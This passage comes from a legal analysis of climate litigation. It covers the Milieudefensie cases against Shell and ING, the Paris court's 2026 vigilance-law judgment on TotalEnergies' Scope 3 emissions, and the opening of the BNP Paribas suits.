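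The Attorney-General and Advocate-General will next give the Supreme Court an independent, non-binding opinion. In July 2026 Milieudefensie expected this opinion by the end of the year and a judgment in the first half of 2027. Chambers and Partners' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) puts both slightly later, with the opinion in the last quarter of 2026 or the first quarter of 2027 and the judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. Even if the claimants win, the judgment might come too late for a 2030 target to have much effect, particularly if the Supreme Court refers the case to another appeal court to decide the percentage.

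### The second suit

In April 2026 Milieudefensie filed another suit against Shell in the Netherlands. It wants Shell to stop drilling for new oil and gas fields and to reduce its CO2 emissions step by step between 2030 and 2050. The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation* places the suit in a trend of claimants asking courts to require specific conduct instead of a general result. Shell was due to file its defence later that year.

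The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that the new suit builds on the appeal court's remark that Shell's planned new fields might conflict with its duty. Shell calls the claim unrealistic and says it repeats many arguments that the court dismissed in 2024. The demand for further emissions cuts may repeat those arguments, but the court did not decide the question of new fields.

A ban on new fields avoids the problem of dividing a global target among companies. If the world must cut emissions by 45%, one company's share could be more or less than that, but if the world needs no new fields, every company's share of them is zero. In the IEA's net-zero scenario, existing fields and approved projects meet demand without new oil and gas projects that have long lead times. Shell can still object that this is one scenario among many. The IEA itself calls it "a path, not the path" to net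 zero, and existing supply is enough only if demand for oil and gas falls as fast as the scenario assumes.

A ban would also address the resale problem, since Shell could not comply by trading less of other companies' oil. In 2024 Shell expected about a quarter of its oil and gas production in 2030 to come from some 80 fields that had not been producing in 2021. If its own production still causes about 319 Mt of customer emissions a year by then, those fields would account for about 80 Mt. Under the American replacement estimate, leaving all their oil and gas in the ground would save between 16 and 48 Mt a year. The suit could save less by 2030, because some of the fields have already started producing or will start before any judgment.

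The ban's effect would depend largely on how a court worded it. If Shell could sell its undeveloped fields, the buyer could drill them and the oil would reach the market anyway. An order that also barred such sales would prevent this, but it would restrict Shell's property rights as well as its conduct. Even then, the oil might not stay in the ground if the government could withdraw an unused licence and give it to a competitor.

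## Can a bank be ordered to cut the emissions it finances?

Milieudefensie sued ING in the Amsterdam District Court on 28 March 2025, four months after The Hague Court of Appeal dismissed its claims against Shell. Both suits rest on the Dutch duty of care, but ING is further from the emissions than Shell, which sells fossil fuels. ING lends to the companies that extract them and to the factories, airlines and households that burn them.

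Milieudefensie and ING had exchanged letters for over a year. According to Milieudefensie's *All legal documents of our Climate Case against ING*, the group announced in January 2024 that it would sue unless ING aligned its climate policy with the Paris Agreement. In January 2025, after the Shell judgment, it sent adjusted demands, which ING called "not realistic or reasonable".

### The orders sought

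Milieudefensie's *Summons* (2025) seeks orders against ING, mainly for percentage cuts in the emissions of everything the bank finances, including its clients' Scope 3 emissions. The orders would, as far as possible, take effect immediately, even if ING appealed.

| Emissions to cut | Base year | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All CO2 | 2019 | 48% | 65% | 80% | 99% |
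| All greenhouse gases | 2019 | 43% | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| CO2 from electricity and heat | 2022 | 71.5% | 100% | 103.3% | 104.2% |
| CO2 from the rest of the energy sector | 2022 | 46.5% | 81.3% | 98.8% | 124.8% |
| CO2 from industry | 2022 | 30.1% | 55.7% | 76.1% | 97.7% |
| CO2 from transport | 2022 | 43.4% | 70.3% | 86.7% | 98.8% |
| CO2 from buildings | 2022 | 50.2% | 75.7% | 90.4% | 99.8% |
| Oil companies, Scopes 1 and 2 | 2022 | 62.9% | 79.4% | 92.1% | 97.9% |
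| Gas companies, Scopes 1 and 2 | 2022 | 65% | 81.9% | 92.8% | 98.3% |
| Coal, Scope 3 | 2022 | 79.3% | 92.6% | 96% | 99.4% |
| Oil, Scope 3 | 2022 | 44.4% | 70.3% | 86.1% | 97.9% |
| Gas, Scope 3 | 2022 | 41.5% | 78.3% | 89.5% | 97.7% |

The figures for total emissions come from the UN's climate science panel, which estimates that cuts of this size would give the world a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The other figures come from the International Energy Agency's net-zero scenario. A cut of more than 100% means the sector removes more CO2 than it emits.

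Milieudefensie also wants separate cuts by 2030 for parts of some sectors: 19.2% for steel, 21% for cement, 29.3% for road transport, 18.7% for shipping and 40.5% for homes, with no cut for aviation. The sector figures are for advanced economies, while the sub-sector figures are for the whole world, so a bank that exactly met the targets for road transport, shipping and aviation would almost certainly miss the 43.4% target for transport as a whole.

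ING would also have to:

- stop all new finance, within three months of the judgment, for any company involved in exploring or developing new oil and gas fields, or in opening or expanding coal mines;
- end its existing finance for such companies within twelve months;
- ask its large corporate clients every year for a plan showing how they will contribute to net zero by 2050;
- lower its clients' emissions intensity in each sector, in line with the same scenario;
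- meet the targets separately for its own loans and investments, for the assets it manages for others, and for the share and bond sales it arranges.

The ban on finance covers whole corporate groups, so ING could not lend to an oil company's wind-power subsidiary while another subsidiary was developing a new field. This keeps an ING loan for a wind farm from freeing the group's other money for drilling, but it also stops ING from financing the kind of project that Milieudefensie wants more of.

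If the court thinks the fixed percentages are too rigid, Milieudefensie suggests annual cuts that follow the agency's latest scenario. The court could also order lower percentages, require only substantial best efforts, or merely declare that ING acts unlawfully if it does not reduce its emissions in line with limiting warming to 1.5°C.

### Contribution or direct link

Milieudefensie argues that banks contribute to climate change because companies need money to build power stations, aircraft and oil platforms, and nearly all outside funding passes through banks, which lend it, arrange the sale of shares and bonds, or manage it for investors. Without banks, it argues, these activities could not take place, or not on anything like their present scale. It then uses PCAF's method to measure each bank's contribution. For ING the result is at least 262 million tonnes (Mt) a year, about 1.7 times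 the emissions of the Netherlands and 0.49% of the world's.

ING answers that its clients emit these gases. Summarising its defence, ING (2026) describes 99.99% of its reported emissions as "paper emissions", which accounting rules allocate to the bank.

Banks as a group clearly contribute to emissions, since the economy could not run without them. But this doesn't show how much one bank's loans add, and neither does the attribution formula. An oil company might have borrowed elsewhere or paid for a new field out of its profits if ING had not lent to it.

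Under the OECD's test, whether a company contributed to a harm depends on how much it added to the risk, how foreseeable the harm was and what it did to prevent it. Milieudefensie's case against ING is strongest on foreseeability. It argues that ING has shown awareness of the danger since 2002 and of its own part in it since 2007.

Milieudefensie argues that ING's years of talking to clients have had no effect, citing as proof a letter in which the bank wrote that most oil and gas companies extract from both existing and new fields. If that is right, ING may have moved from being directly linked to the harm to contributing to it, since OHCHR thinks a bank can contribute by failing to take reasonable steps over time. ING maintains that it has taken such steps. The remaining factor, whether ING's loans raised the risk, is the hardest for Milieudefensie to establish. It depends largely on whether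 other lenders would have provided the money instead.

The choice between "contribute" and "directly linked" matters less here than in a claim for compensation. Under the UN and OECD standards, a bank that is only directly linked to a harm should still use its leverage to prevent it, and Milieudefensie is asking for prevention. These standards do not bind the court, however, and the claim also needs a basis in Dutch tort law.

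Milieudefensie relies partly on the Dutch rules about creating dangerous situations, which the appeal court declined to apply directly to Shell. A court applying these rules considers how serious and how likely the damage is, what the defendant knew, the kind of conduct, and how burdensome precautions would be. The rules cover a defendant's own dangerous conduct, so Milieudefensie has to argue that lending is itself dangerous, which is easier for a loan that opens a new oil field than for a mortgage.

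### Control over clients

Milieudefensie argues that ING has "full control" over whether to finance an activity, and therefore over the emissions connected with its decisions. It adds that ING has set targets for these emissions, which would make little sense if it had no influence over them. The appeal court used the same argument against Shell.

ING controls its own lending but has only some influence over what its clients emit. According to Milieudefensie, the bank could use that influence by telling clients what it expects, writing climate conditions into loan contracts, charging more when clients miss their targets, and refusing to renew loans if nothing changes. On this view, ING could keep most of its clients, because its financed emissions would fall as theirs did.

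ING already does some of this. In 2023 it collected data on the climate plans of about 2,000 clients and graded them as advanced, moderate or low. Its 2024 climate report, which Milieudefensie quotes, calls engagement with clients "our biggest lever for change". But ING wants to decide for itself when to end a relationship, and it argues that it cannot play its role in the economy if a court forces it to leave clients or restricts how it can help them.

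Both standards generally treat ending a relationship as a last resort, so the three-month deadline is the hardest demand to defend. A company halfway through developing a field could hardly abandon it in that time. The twelve-month deadline has more support. Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign, expects financial institutions to escalate if engagement has not achieved its aim within twelve months, although escalation can mean a milder step than ending the relationship.

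Milieudefensie accepts that ING would have to respect the law when ending loans early, and many loan contracts may not allow early termination. ING could instead sell the loans to another bank, which would end ING's involvement but leave the client with the same money.

### A legal target for financed emissions

Milieudefensie argues that a court can set a target for financed emissions because PCAF's method is an accepted way to measure them. ING uses the method in its own reports, and EU rules on sustainability reporting and bank disclosure refer to it. Milieudefensie thinks ING should use estimates for clients that publish no data.

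The target for total emissions would use 2019 as its baseline, but ING never measured its total financed emissions for that year. Milieudefensie estimates them at 308 Mt of greenhouse gases, by extending a trend line backwards from the bank's figures for 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It excluded 2021 as an outlier. ING has reported clients' Scope 3 emissions only for 2023 and 2024, so Milieudefensie assumed the same ratio to Scopes 1 and 2 in earlier years. A 43% cut from 308 Mt would leave about 176 Mt. If the true 2019 total was 10% lower, ING would have to cut another 18 Mt to comply. Milieudefensie has asked ING for better figures, and the court can order the bank to provide them.

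Changes in company values would cause more trouble. If ING had cut its financed emissions to 57% of their 2019 level, exactly on target, and the value of its clients then fell by a quarter just before the end of 2030, its financed emissions would rise to 76% of the 2019 level. ING would be in breach without having made a new loan. The real effect would be smaller, because share prices do not affect mortgages or most loans to unlisted companies. A court could avoid the problem by correcting for changes in value or requiring only best efforts.

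ING mainly objects that it could meet the target without helping the climate. If it sold all its mortgages and business loans, nearly all its reported emissions would disappear, but the borrowers would emit as much as before. ING calls this "paper decarbonisation". It also argues that financing a client's switch to cleaner technology can at first raise the bank's reported emissions. Milieudefensie replies that the world's carbon budget is too small for a general exception for such loans, and that ING can compensate for them by reducing its other high-emission lending.

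Milieudefensie still has a good reason to want a total. ING's method, Terra, sets targets sector by sector and relies mainly on emissions intensity. According to Climate Case Chart's *Milieudefensie v. ING Group and ING Bank*, Milieudefensie objects that Terra leaves out 70% of ING's financed emissions and all emissions from the share and bond sales ING arranges. Milieudefensie (2026) also reports that ING's financed emissions rose by 15% in 2025. It gives no breakdown, so the rise could reflect more lending, higher emissions by clients, or changes in values and data.

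The sector targets partly answer the appeal court's objection in the Shell case that a world average does not suit one company, because they allow for how fast each sector can change. They do not show that each bank should follow the average for its sector. The 2030 figures for oil and gas are also well above the 28% and 23% that the parties in that case took from the agency's 2023 scenario, probably because Milieudefensie prefers figures for advanced economies to world averages where it can get them. Using those figures may be fair for a Dutch bank, but ING also lends to companies outside those economies.

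### What banking law already requires

According to ING, the EU deliberately left companies and banks free to choose how they contribute to the climate transition. EU law requires them to report on their plans and requires banks to manage climate-related risks to their own finances, but it does not set how much banks must cut the emissions they finance. ING says that legislators rejected policies that would force banks out of high-emission sectors, because industry needs money to change and because banks should above all keep the financial system stable. It accuses Milieudefensie of asking the court for "pseudo-legislation".

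Milieudefensie can rely on the appeal court's finding against Shell that a company's duty of care goes beyond obeying existing rules. Milieudefensie adds that the Dutch Supreme Court has used non-binding guidelines as a starting point in other tort cases, including a 2018 case about excavation work. It also cites research published by the European Central Bank, which found that a fast transition would benefit companies, households and the financial system.

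Banking rules mostly protect a bank and its depositors from losses. If ING sells a risky oil loan to an investment fund, its own exposure falls and a bank supervisor may be satisfied, although the oil company's emissions stay the same. These rules therefore seem unlikely to settle what ING owes to people endangered by climate change. ING has a better argument where legislators considered and rejected a specific duty, because a court would then be imposing a duty they had decided against.

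ING also claims that an unwritten norm can exist only if it is "intuitively clear to everyone". This seems too strict, because the appeal court found that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions even though Shell and many others disputed it. ING's argument is much stronger against the percentage cuts that Milieudefensie wants. ING says that no significant bank or company in the world accepts Milieudefensie's approach as a legal obligation. Milieudefensie replies that the OECD Guidelines call for absolute targets that include Scope 3 emissions, and that the appeal court overlooked this in the Shell case. But the Guidelines do not specify a percentage.

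### Refinancing on top of substitution

ING's most important defence is that an order would achieve nothing. "Our clients' activities will just be financed by another bank," ING states on its website. This adds a second layer to the substitution argument in the Shell case. When a bank withdraws money, other lenders may replace the money first, and substitution matters only if the client still ends up producing less:

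net cut = gross cut × (1 − share of money refinanced) × (1 − share of output substituted)

In an illustrative example, which is not an estimate for ING, a bank withdraws money that supports oil production causing 100 Mt of emissions. Other lenders replace 80% of the money, so production falls by a fifth, which would cut emissions by 20 Mt if rival producers did not respond. But rivals replace half of the lost output, so the net cut is 10 Mt, or 10% of the original 100 Mt.

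The table shows the net cut, in Mt, under other assumptions. The 40% and 80% columns match the range for withheld American production that Milieudefensie's experts cited against Shell.

| Money refinanced | Rivals replace 40% of lost output | Rivals replace 50% | Rivals replace 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| 80% | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 95% | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |

Small differences in the share of the money that other lenders replace matter most when that share is close to 100%. The net cut halves if the share rises from 80% to 90%, and doubles if it falls from 80% to 60%. ING's summary of its defence contains no estimate of the share.

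The formula also assumes that output falls in proportion to the money lost. A client that loses a fifth of its funding might keep producing as before by paying its shareholders less. But if a bank provides a tenth of the money for a new field that cannot go ahead without that money, refusing the loan prevents all of the field's output, which is ten times the bank's calculated share. Even if every client finds another lender, the replacement loans may cost more, which could make some projects unprofitable.

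The calculation is most useful for new fossil fuel projects, because these need money before they can emit anything. If ING refuses a mortgage on an existing house with a gas boiler, whoever lives there still has to heat it, so emissions don't fall even if no other bank offers a loan. Finance affects a home's emissions mainly when it pays for insulation or a heat pump. Milieudefensie's demands on oil and gas clients are therefore likely to do more for the climate than its targets for homes, for each tonne removed from ING's emissions accounts.

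ING's argument that clients can easily find another bank also weakens its case for engagement, because such clients have little reason to accept its conditions. If clients would struggle to replace ING's money, withdrawing it would have some effect. ING could answer that it persuades clients with advice and cheaper loans for green projects, neither of which depends on a threat to stop lending.

ING's warnings about the economy contain a similar tension. In ING's *Milieudefensie's demands won't help the climate*, Arnaud Cohen Stuart, the bank's head of business ethics, said that forcing it to move away from clients "may harm the economy and won't help the transition". But if those clients can all borrow elsewhere on similar terms, they would suffer little harm. Both claims could be partly true if large oil companies switch lenders easily and small firms and homeowners do not, but then ING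 would have most reason to object to the demands that affect small borrowers.

### Milieudefensie's reply

Milieudefensie's main reply is that an order only has to end ING's own unlawful conduct, not solve climate change. The group cites a series of judgments in which courts rejected the excuse that others would continue the same conduct. One is *Urgenda*, in which the Dutch Supreme Court ruled against the Dutch state.

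Most of the climate judgments it cites are about small shares of emissions, which is a different problem from replacement. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the US Environmental Protection Agency argued that rising emissions in China and India would cancel out any cut from cars in the United States. But those emissions would have risen whether or not the United States made the cut, so world emissions would still have been lower with it. When a bank withdraws and another lender steps in as a result, the new loan can cancel the effect of the withdrawal.

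Two Dutch cases are closer precedents. In 2024 The Hague Court of Appeal ordered the Netherlands to stop exporting F-35 fighter jet parts to Israel, and refused to speculate about whether other countries would supply them instead. In 2015 the Supreme Court rejected two internet providers' argument that blocking The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, was pointless because users could turn to similar sites. The providers were intermediaries, like ING. But the arms exports and the copyright infringement were unlawful whoever carried them out. Financing an oil company is lawful unless the duty of care forbids it, and whether it does may depend on whether withdrawing the money would reduce emissions.

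Milieudefensie also disputes that other lenders would step in. It argues that if Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, so do other large companies, including ING's competitors and their clients. It expects a judgment against ING to make other banks more cautious and everyone more confident that others will do their part. Milieudefensie calls this the "flywheel effect", and notes that Germany's Constitutional Court and the Brussels Court of Appeal gave weight to a similar effect between states.

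In the formula, the flywheel effect would lower the share of money refinanced. If that share fell from 80% to 40%, the net cut in the example would rise from 10 to 30 Mt. The effect could start small and grow, because a client has fewer possible replacement lenders as more banks leave it. But a Dutch judgment would bind only ING, and many of the lenders who could replace it are outside the reach of Dutch courts. The appeal court thought the signal an order against Shell might send was too speculative to count. The UN's climate science panel, in a passage Milieudefensie itself quotes, says it is "still unclear" how far climate litigation leads to new rules.

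### The admissibility ruling

Before a Dutch court considers the merits of a class action, it checks whether the organisation may bring the case. In June 2026, ING (2026) filed a separate defence on this issue, arguing that Milieudefensie did not properly represent its supporters because it had misled them into thinking that ING itself emitted the CO2.

On 9 September 2026 the court rejected all of ING's objections and ruled all of Milieudefensie's claims admissible. Nieuws.nl's *Milieudefensie mag klimaatzaak tegen ING doorzetten* (2026) reports that the judges found Milieudefensie's website clear enough about whose emissions were at issue, and noted that the public knows ING is a bank. They also found that the group adequately represented people who care about the climate, and mentioned the nearly 30,000 expressions of support it had received by March 2025.

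ING had also argued that the case should stop because an order would not reduce real emissions. The judges did not rule on this argument because they held that it needs a full assessment. They also left open whether ING has a duty to cut its financed emissions and, if so, by how much.

The parties will now exchange further written arguments, and hearings will probably take place in spring 2027. The Supreme Court may decide the Shell case at about the same time or a few months later. The Amsterdam judges may therefore have to hear the case against ING without the Supreme Court's views on percentages and substitution, which would matter a great deal to them.

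## Does France's vigilance law cover climate change?

On 25 June 2026 the Paris Court of Justice held that France's vigilance law covers climate change, in the first judgment on the merits to address the question. The court ordered TotalEnergies to add its customers' emissions to its vigilance plan, but refused to order any cut in emissions or production. TotalEnergies has appealed. The Dutch judges in the Shell case had to derive a duty from an unwritten standard, whereas the French court had a statute to interpret. The statute's wording explains why the claimants won on coverage but did not get the cuts they wanted.

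Numbers in brackets refer to paragraphs of the French judgment.

### What the law requires

The law of 27 March 2017 applies to companies with their head office in France, according to *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise. A company must have had at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting its subsidiaries, at the end of two consecutive financial years (109). These thresholds give the law a clear boundary, which the Dutch duty of care lacks, but they have little to do with the climate, since an oil trader with 500 staff falls outside the law however much oil it sells.

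Each of these companies must draw up a plan with reasonable measures to identify risks and prevent serious harm to human rights, to people's health and safety, and to the environment. The plan has to cover harm resulting from the activities of the company itself, the companies it controls, and the subcontractors and suppliers with which it has an established relationship. The law does not mention customers. It does list five parts that every plan must contain:

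1. a risk map that identifies, analyses and ranks the risks;
2. procedures for regularly assessing subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers in the light of that map;
3. appropriate measures to reduce risks or prevent serious harm;
4. a system for reporting risks, set up in consultation with trade unions;
5. a system for monitoring the measures and assessing how well they work.

These parts resemble the steps of due diligence under the UN and OECD standards. Dominique Potier, the member of parliament responsible for the bill, called those standards an "ideal and internationally recognised basis" for a plan (119). The company must publish the plan in its management report, along with a report on how it has carried out the plan.

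Anyone with a legal interest can serve formal notice on a company that has not met these obligations. If the company still hasn't complied after three months, a court can order it to comply and add a daily penalty. A separate article deals with compensation. Since a December 2021 reform, only the Paris Court of Justice can hear these cases.

The procedure has been slow. The claimants served notice on TotalEnergies in June 2019 and sued in January 2020, but a pre-trial judge declared the whole case inadmissible in July 2023. According to Columbia Law School's *Recognizing Scope 3, Reserving the Remedy* (2026), one reason was that the alleged ecological damage affected the whole world rather than the claimants' territory in particular. In June 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal let four associations continue because their stated purpose included protecting the environment. It also admitted the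 City of Paris, which had shown that it was particularly vulnerable to climate change, but none of the other local authorities. A town therefore has to show more than the warming that affects everywhere, while an environmental association can sue without identifying a particular victim.

### A global risk with many causes

TotalEnergies argued that the word "environment" in the law does not cover climate change, a global phenomenon with many causes spread across time and space (43). It said the law could only apply to risks a company can prevent and control (45). It also argued that no single company can stop global warming, so the task belongs to states (46). The public prosecutor, who joined the case to give an opinion on this question, also thought the law did not cover climate change (27).

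The law doesn't define "environment", so the court turned to the parliamentary record. Potier's 2016 report had named protecting the planet as one of the bill's central aims and referred to COP21, the conference that produced the Paris Agreement (131–132). The court concluded that legislators intended the word in its broadest sense, including climate change (138). The record is good evidence that they had the climate in mind, but weaker evidence that they expected an oil company's vigilance plan to cover climate change, because none of the passages the court quotes discusses that.

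The court's main answer to the company's argument, in paragraphs 135 and 136, is that the law requires each company to take preventive action, according to its own situation, against the serious risks its activities contribute to. The law does not aim to hold companies liable for the risks of climate change resulting from all human activity since the Industrial Revolution. The duty is an obligation of means, so the company must make a proper effort but does not have to guarantee a result.

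TotalEnergies had treated a company as either fully responsible for climate change or not responsible at all. The court's approach makes it unnecessary to show that one company could stop the warming, or even to decide how large its share must be. Notre Affaire à Tous (2026), the association that led the case, puts the group's emissions at 376 million tonnes (Mt), nearly 1% of the world total. The court did not rely on that percentage, and found it enough that the group's emissions "undisputedly" contribute to warming (150). A minimum share also matters less under an obligation of means, because what counts as a reasonable effort can vary with the size of the contribution.

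The court also reached this conclusion on human rights grounds. It cited the European Court of Human Rights' 2024 judgment against Switzerland and the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion, and reasoned that identifying climate risks is part of preventing serious human rights violations (139). This could matter on appeal, because even if the judges read "environment" more narrowly, TotalEnergies would still have to explain why climate change doesn't fall under the law's protection of human rights and health.

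The court also rejected the argument that climate change belongs only in a company's sustainability report, because reporting is a separate obligation and cannot narrow the vigilance law (147–148). It noted that most companies covered by the law, including TotalEnergies, already name climate risks in their plans (149). TotalEnergies had said it did so only for transparency (48). A company that volunteers information may thus help to establish its own duty, which could make other companies more guarded about what they disclose. Debevoise instead advises companies to make their plans, sustainability reports and public commitments consistent.

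### Why customers' emissions count

Scope 3 emissions were the harder question. TotalEnergies had included its Scope 1 and 2 emissions in the plan, but argued that emissions from burning its fuel come from its customers, whom it does not control and whom the law does not mention (49). It added that these emissions already count as another company's Scope 1 emissions (50).

The court asked whether the emissions "result" from the group's own activities, which the law covers, and did not try to add customers to the law's list. To result from something ordinarily means to be its consequence or effect (156), so the answer depended on how strong the causal link is between producing oil and gas and the emissions from burning them (157).

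The court found a very strong link between producing oil and gas and the emissions from burning them. It reasoned that companies extract oil and gas to sell them for use (174), and that extracting, refining and selling a barrel of oil inevitably leads to its combustion, wherever and whenever that happens, which releases a quantifiable amount of CO2 (175). TotalEnergies had also acknowledged that it can affect its customers' emissions through its investments and the mix of energy it sells (181). Given this causal link and influence, the court held that Scope 3 emissions are among the harmful effects of the group's own activities (182), and that its vigilance plan must therefore identify them (183).

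*TotalEnergies* (2026), a commentary from NYU's Stern business school, describes this as a two-part test. The causal part comes from the wording of the law. The second part, influence over customers, isn't in the law, but it addresses the company's objection that it could be responsible only for what it controls. An oil company decides how much to invest in oil and in electricity, even though it doesn't control whether a motorist drives to work.

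Under the UN and OECD standards, by contrast, a company with little leverage over a harm is still involved in it. If a plan has to cover only the harms a company can influence, a company with little influence has a defence that the standards would not allow. The court found both influence and a strong causal link, so it did not say whether the causal link would have been enough by itself.

### The certainty that oil will burn

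In most industries, the buyer decides how a product is used. A steelmaker's beams may end up in a hospital or in a coal-fired power station. An oil buyer has far less choice. Some oil goes into plastics and asphalt, but most of it has no other use than to be burned. The customer's decision to burn it is therefore a poor reason for treating the emissions as the customer's alone. The court calls the link between production and combustion "inherent" in its press summary, Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (2026).

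The certainty that oil will be burned also makes the harm measurable. A company can estimate the emissions from the amount of oil it sells, without knowing who will burn it, where or when, and TotalEnergies has published such estimates since 2016 (178). In a case about a poisoned river, by contrast, not knowing where the poison went would be a serious gap in the evidence.

The Paris court drew on *Finch*, a 2024 case in which the UK Supreme Court considered whether a county council had to consider emissions from burning the oil before it approved an oil project. The British judges said the site operators had these emissions "entirely within their control", because oil left in the ground causes none (177). The Paris court also cited *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in October 2025. *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields*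 (Drugmand, 2026) quotes Greenpeace's summary of that decision, which is that states must assess emissions from burning fossil fuels, including those abroad, before they approve a project.

Norway's highest court has since taken the same view. On 13 November 2026, a grand chamber of eleven justices ruled that the government's approvals of three North Sea oil and gas fields were invalid because the environmental assessments had left out combustion emissions. Two of the fields were already producing. Drugmand reports that the energy ministry must reassess the approvals, but that the ruling does not require the fields to shut down. *Energy minister can still develop Norway’s oil and gas industry* (Norway's News in English, 2026) describes the remaining task as making sure further new fields fit emissions policy. *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back* (Green, 2026) finds both advances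 and setbacks in the judgment.

These rulings concern what a government must examine before it approves a project. They support the Paris court's view that the emissions from burning oil are an effect of extracting it. They give less support to an order to cut production, since a government that has counted the emissions may still be able to approve the oil field.

A barrel that TotalEnergies extracts will almost certainly burn, but if the company left it in the ground, a competitor might sell another barrel instead. This substitution problem helped defeat the Scope 3 claim against Shell. TotalEnergies argued that the measures the claimants wanted would be ineffective (25), and the claimants replied that nobody had to verify the measures' global effect (189). The court could leave this dispute unresolved while it was deciding only what belongs on a risk map, but the question may be harder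 to avoid once a judge has to decide whether a particular measure is reasonable.

The reasoning also applies better to oil the group extracts than to fuel it buys from others and resells, since others would extract the oil for that fuel anyway. The court's order covers all Scope 3 emissions without distinguishing between the two.

### What the court refused

The claimants wanted TotalEnergies to reduce its oil and gas output, or the related emissions, along a set pathway, and to drop new fields for which it had not yet made a final investment decision. They also asked for a penalty of 0.01% of its average annual turnover for each day of delay, or €10 million a day for every €100 billion of turnover.

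| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Add Scope 3 emissions to the risk map | Granted |
| Add measures that address those emissions | Granted, but the company chooses the measures |
| List specific dangers, such as drought and flooding | Left to the company |
| Cut oil and gas along a set pathway, and stop new fields | Outside the court's powers under the vigilance law |
| Order measures under the article on compensation | Dismissed |
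| Order measures to prevent ecological damage under the Civil Code | Postponed |
| Impose a daily penalty | Not imposed |

In paragraphs 214 to 220, the court explained why it refused to order the cuts. The vigilance law lets a judge order a company to meet its obligations, including the obligation to put appropriate measures in its plan. But the legislature left the choice of measures to the company, so a judge cannot prescribe them in detail. The court declined to set a target for the same reason. It regarded the 1.5°C limit as an important benchmark, but one that the parties to the Paris Agreement had set as an objective for themselves.

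The Hague Court of Appeal also declined to set a target for Shell, because it could not find a percentage that applied to a single company. The Paris judges did not compare percentages, because they read the vigilance law as not allowing them to order a specific cut from TotalEnergies, even if every climate scientist agreed on the right one.

The Civil Code might let the judge choose the measures, since its article 1252 allows a court to order "reasonable measures" to prevent or end ecological damage. The court postponed the claim under this article until it knows what TotalEnergies will add to its plan (253–254). The claim therefore remains available, as the legal scholar Marta Torre-Schaub notes in *Corporate Duty of Vigilance in Climate Litigation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). The claimants would still face difficult arguments from TotalEnergies, which maintains that article 1252 requires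 proof of fault and of a causal link (236), and that the risk comes from the world's overall balance of emissions, not from one company's (246). The objection about a global risk with many causes failed under the vigilance law, but it could return under article 1252, where the test is different.

### The order and the appeal

TotalEnergies has six months from formal service of the judgment to complete its plan, so the deadline cannot fall before 25 December 2026. The order applies despite the appeal, unless the appeal court suspends it. The company must also pay each of the five claimants €20,000 towards their legal costs.

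On the day of the judgment, TotalEnergies (2026) noted "with satisfaction" that the court had not restricted its oil and gas projects, and said it would complete the plan. A month later, on 27 July, TotalEnergies (2026) announced an appeal. It repeated that the law does not cover climate change, and quoted the prosecutor's view that climate change is "essentially a responsibility of the international community of States". It also argued that it does not decide whether motorists drive petrol or electric cars, and that the court's approach would make defence, aircraft and car companies responsible for how customers use their products.

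This is probably right for cars and aircraft. A petrol car will almost certainly burn petrol, and its manufacturer decides how much it needs per kilometre, so both the causal link and the influence are present. Weapons are a less obvious case, because their harm depends far more on the buyer's decisions.

TotalEnergies' best new argument may be that the EU's due diligence directive leaves out customers' activities. The Paris court used that directive to support its finding that "environment" includes the climate (141–144), so the company can argue that it should also guide the judges on customers. The claimants can answer that the directive allows member states to set stricter rules, and that the French law predates it and has its own wording.

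### Paperwork or a first step

Critics could object that the judgment will produce only paperwork. TotalEnergies already publishes its Scope 3 emissions and intends to complete the plan partly using its sustainability report. If it merely moves text from one chapter of its annual report to another, oil use will not fall. The industry press was largely unconcerned, and World Oil's *French court sides with TotalEnergies in climate lawsuit* (2026) presented the outcome as a victory for the company.

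A vigilance plan's risk map determines the rest of the plan (204, 210). A sustainability report mainly has to inform its readers, but once a risk is on the vigilance map, the company must also adopt measures against it, carry them out and monitor them. A court can check whether those measures are reasonable, concrete, coherent and suited to the risk (218). The map must also rank the risks. TotalEnergies' Scope 3 emissions are ten times its Scopes 1 and 2 combined, so a plan that ranked them accurately but still put most of its effort into Scopes 1 and 2 would be hard to defend. In *TotalEnergies dealt another blow in Court* (2026), the environmental law group ClientEarth expects the court's oversight to continue when the new plan appears.

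The strength of the reply depends on how strictly the court reviews the measures. TotalEnergies expects its Scope 3 emissions to rise from 342 Mt in 2024 to around 400 Mt by 2030 (167). That increase of about 58 Mt would exceed its current Scope 1 and 2 emissions combined. Its main commitment on customers' emissions is to lower the carbon intensity of the energy it sells, which can fall while total emissions rise. A judge who cannot set a target could still ask how a plan reduces a risk that the company expects to grow. TotalEnergies might answer that its gas replaces coal, or that its electricity sales help customers give up oil, and the judge would then have to assess those claims.

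Columbia Law School sees two ways the court could assess the measures. It might check only that they meet the law's requirements, or it might find that it must compare them with recognised climate pathways to judge them. The first approach is closer to the text of the judgment. It would let the court reject a plan that offered only staff training, for example, but perhaps not one with plausible measures that are too small. In Verfassungsblog's *Mapping the Future* (2026), the lawyer Alessandra Lehmen argues that the measures "cannot be cosmetic" but accepts that the judgment may prove inconclusive.

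The case returns to court on 21 January 2027, before a pre-trial judge whose job is to prepare the case. A decision on the measures will therefore probably come later, and the appeal court could overturn the judgment first. TotalEnergies also updates its plan every year. It published six plans between the start of the lawsuit and the hearing in February 2026 (39), and the court examined the latest, for 2024. The company may have replaced the completed plan by the time a judge rules on it.

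## Does the vigilance law reach BNP Paribas's loans?

In February 2023, campaign groups brought two suits under the vigilance law against BNP Paribas, France's largest bank. One concerns its financing of oil and gas companies, and the other its financing of Marfrig, a Brazilian beef producer that the claimants link to illegal deforestation in the Amazon. The Paris Court of Justice has not yet decided either case on the merits.

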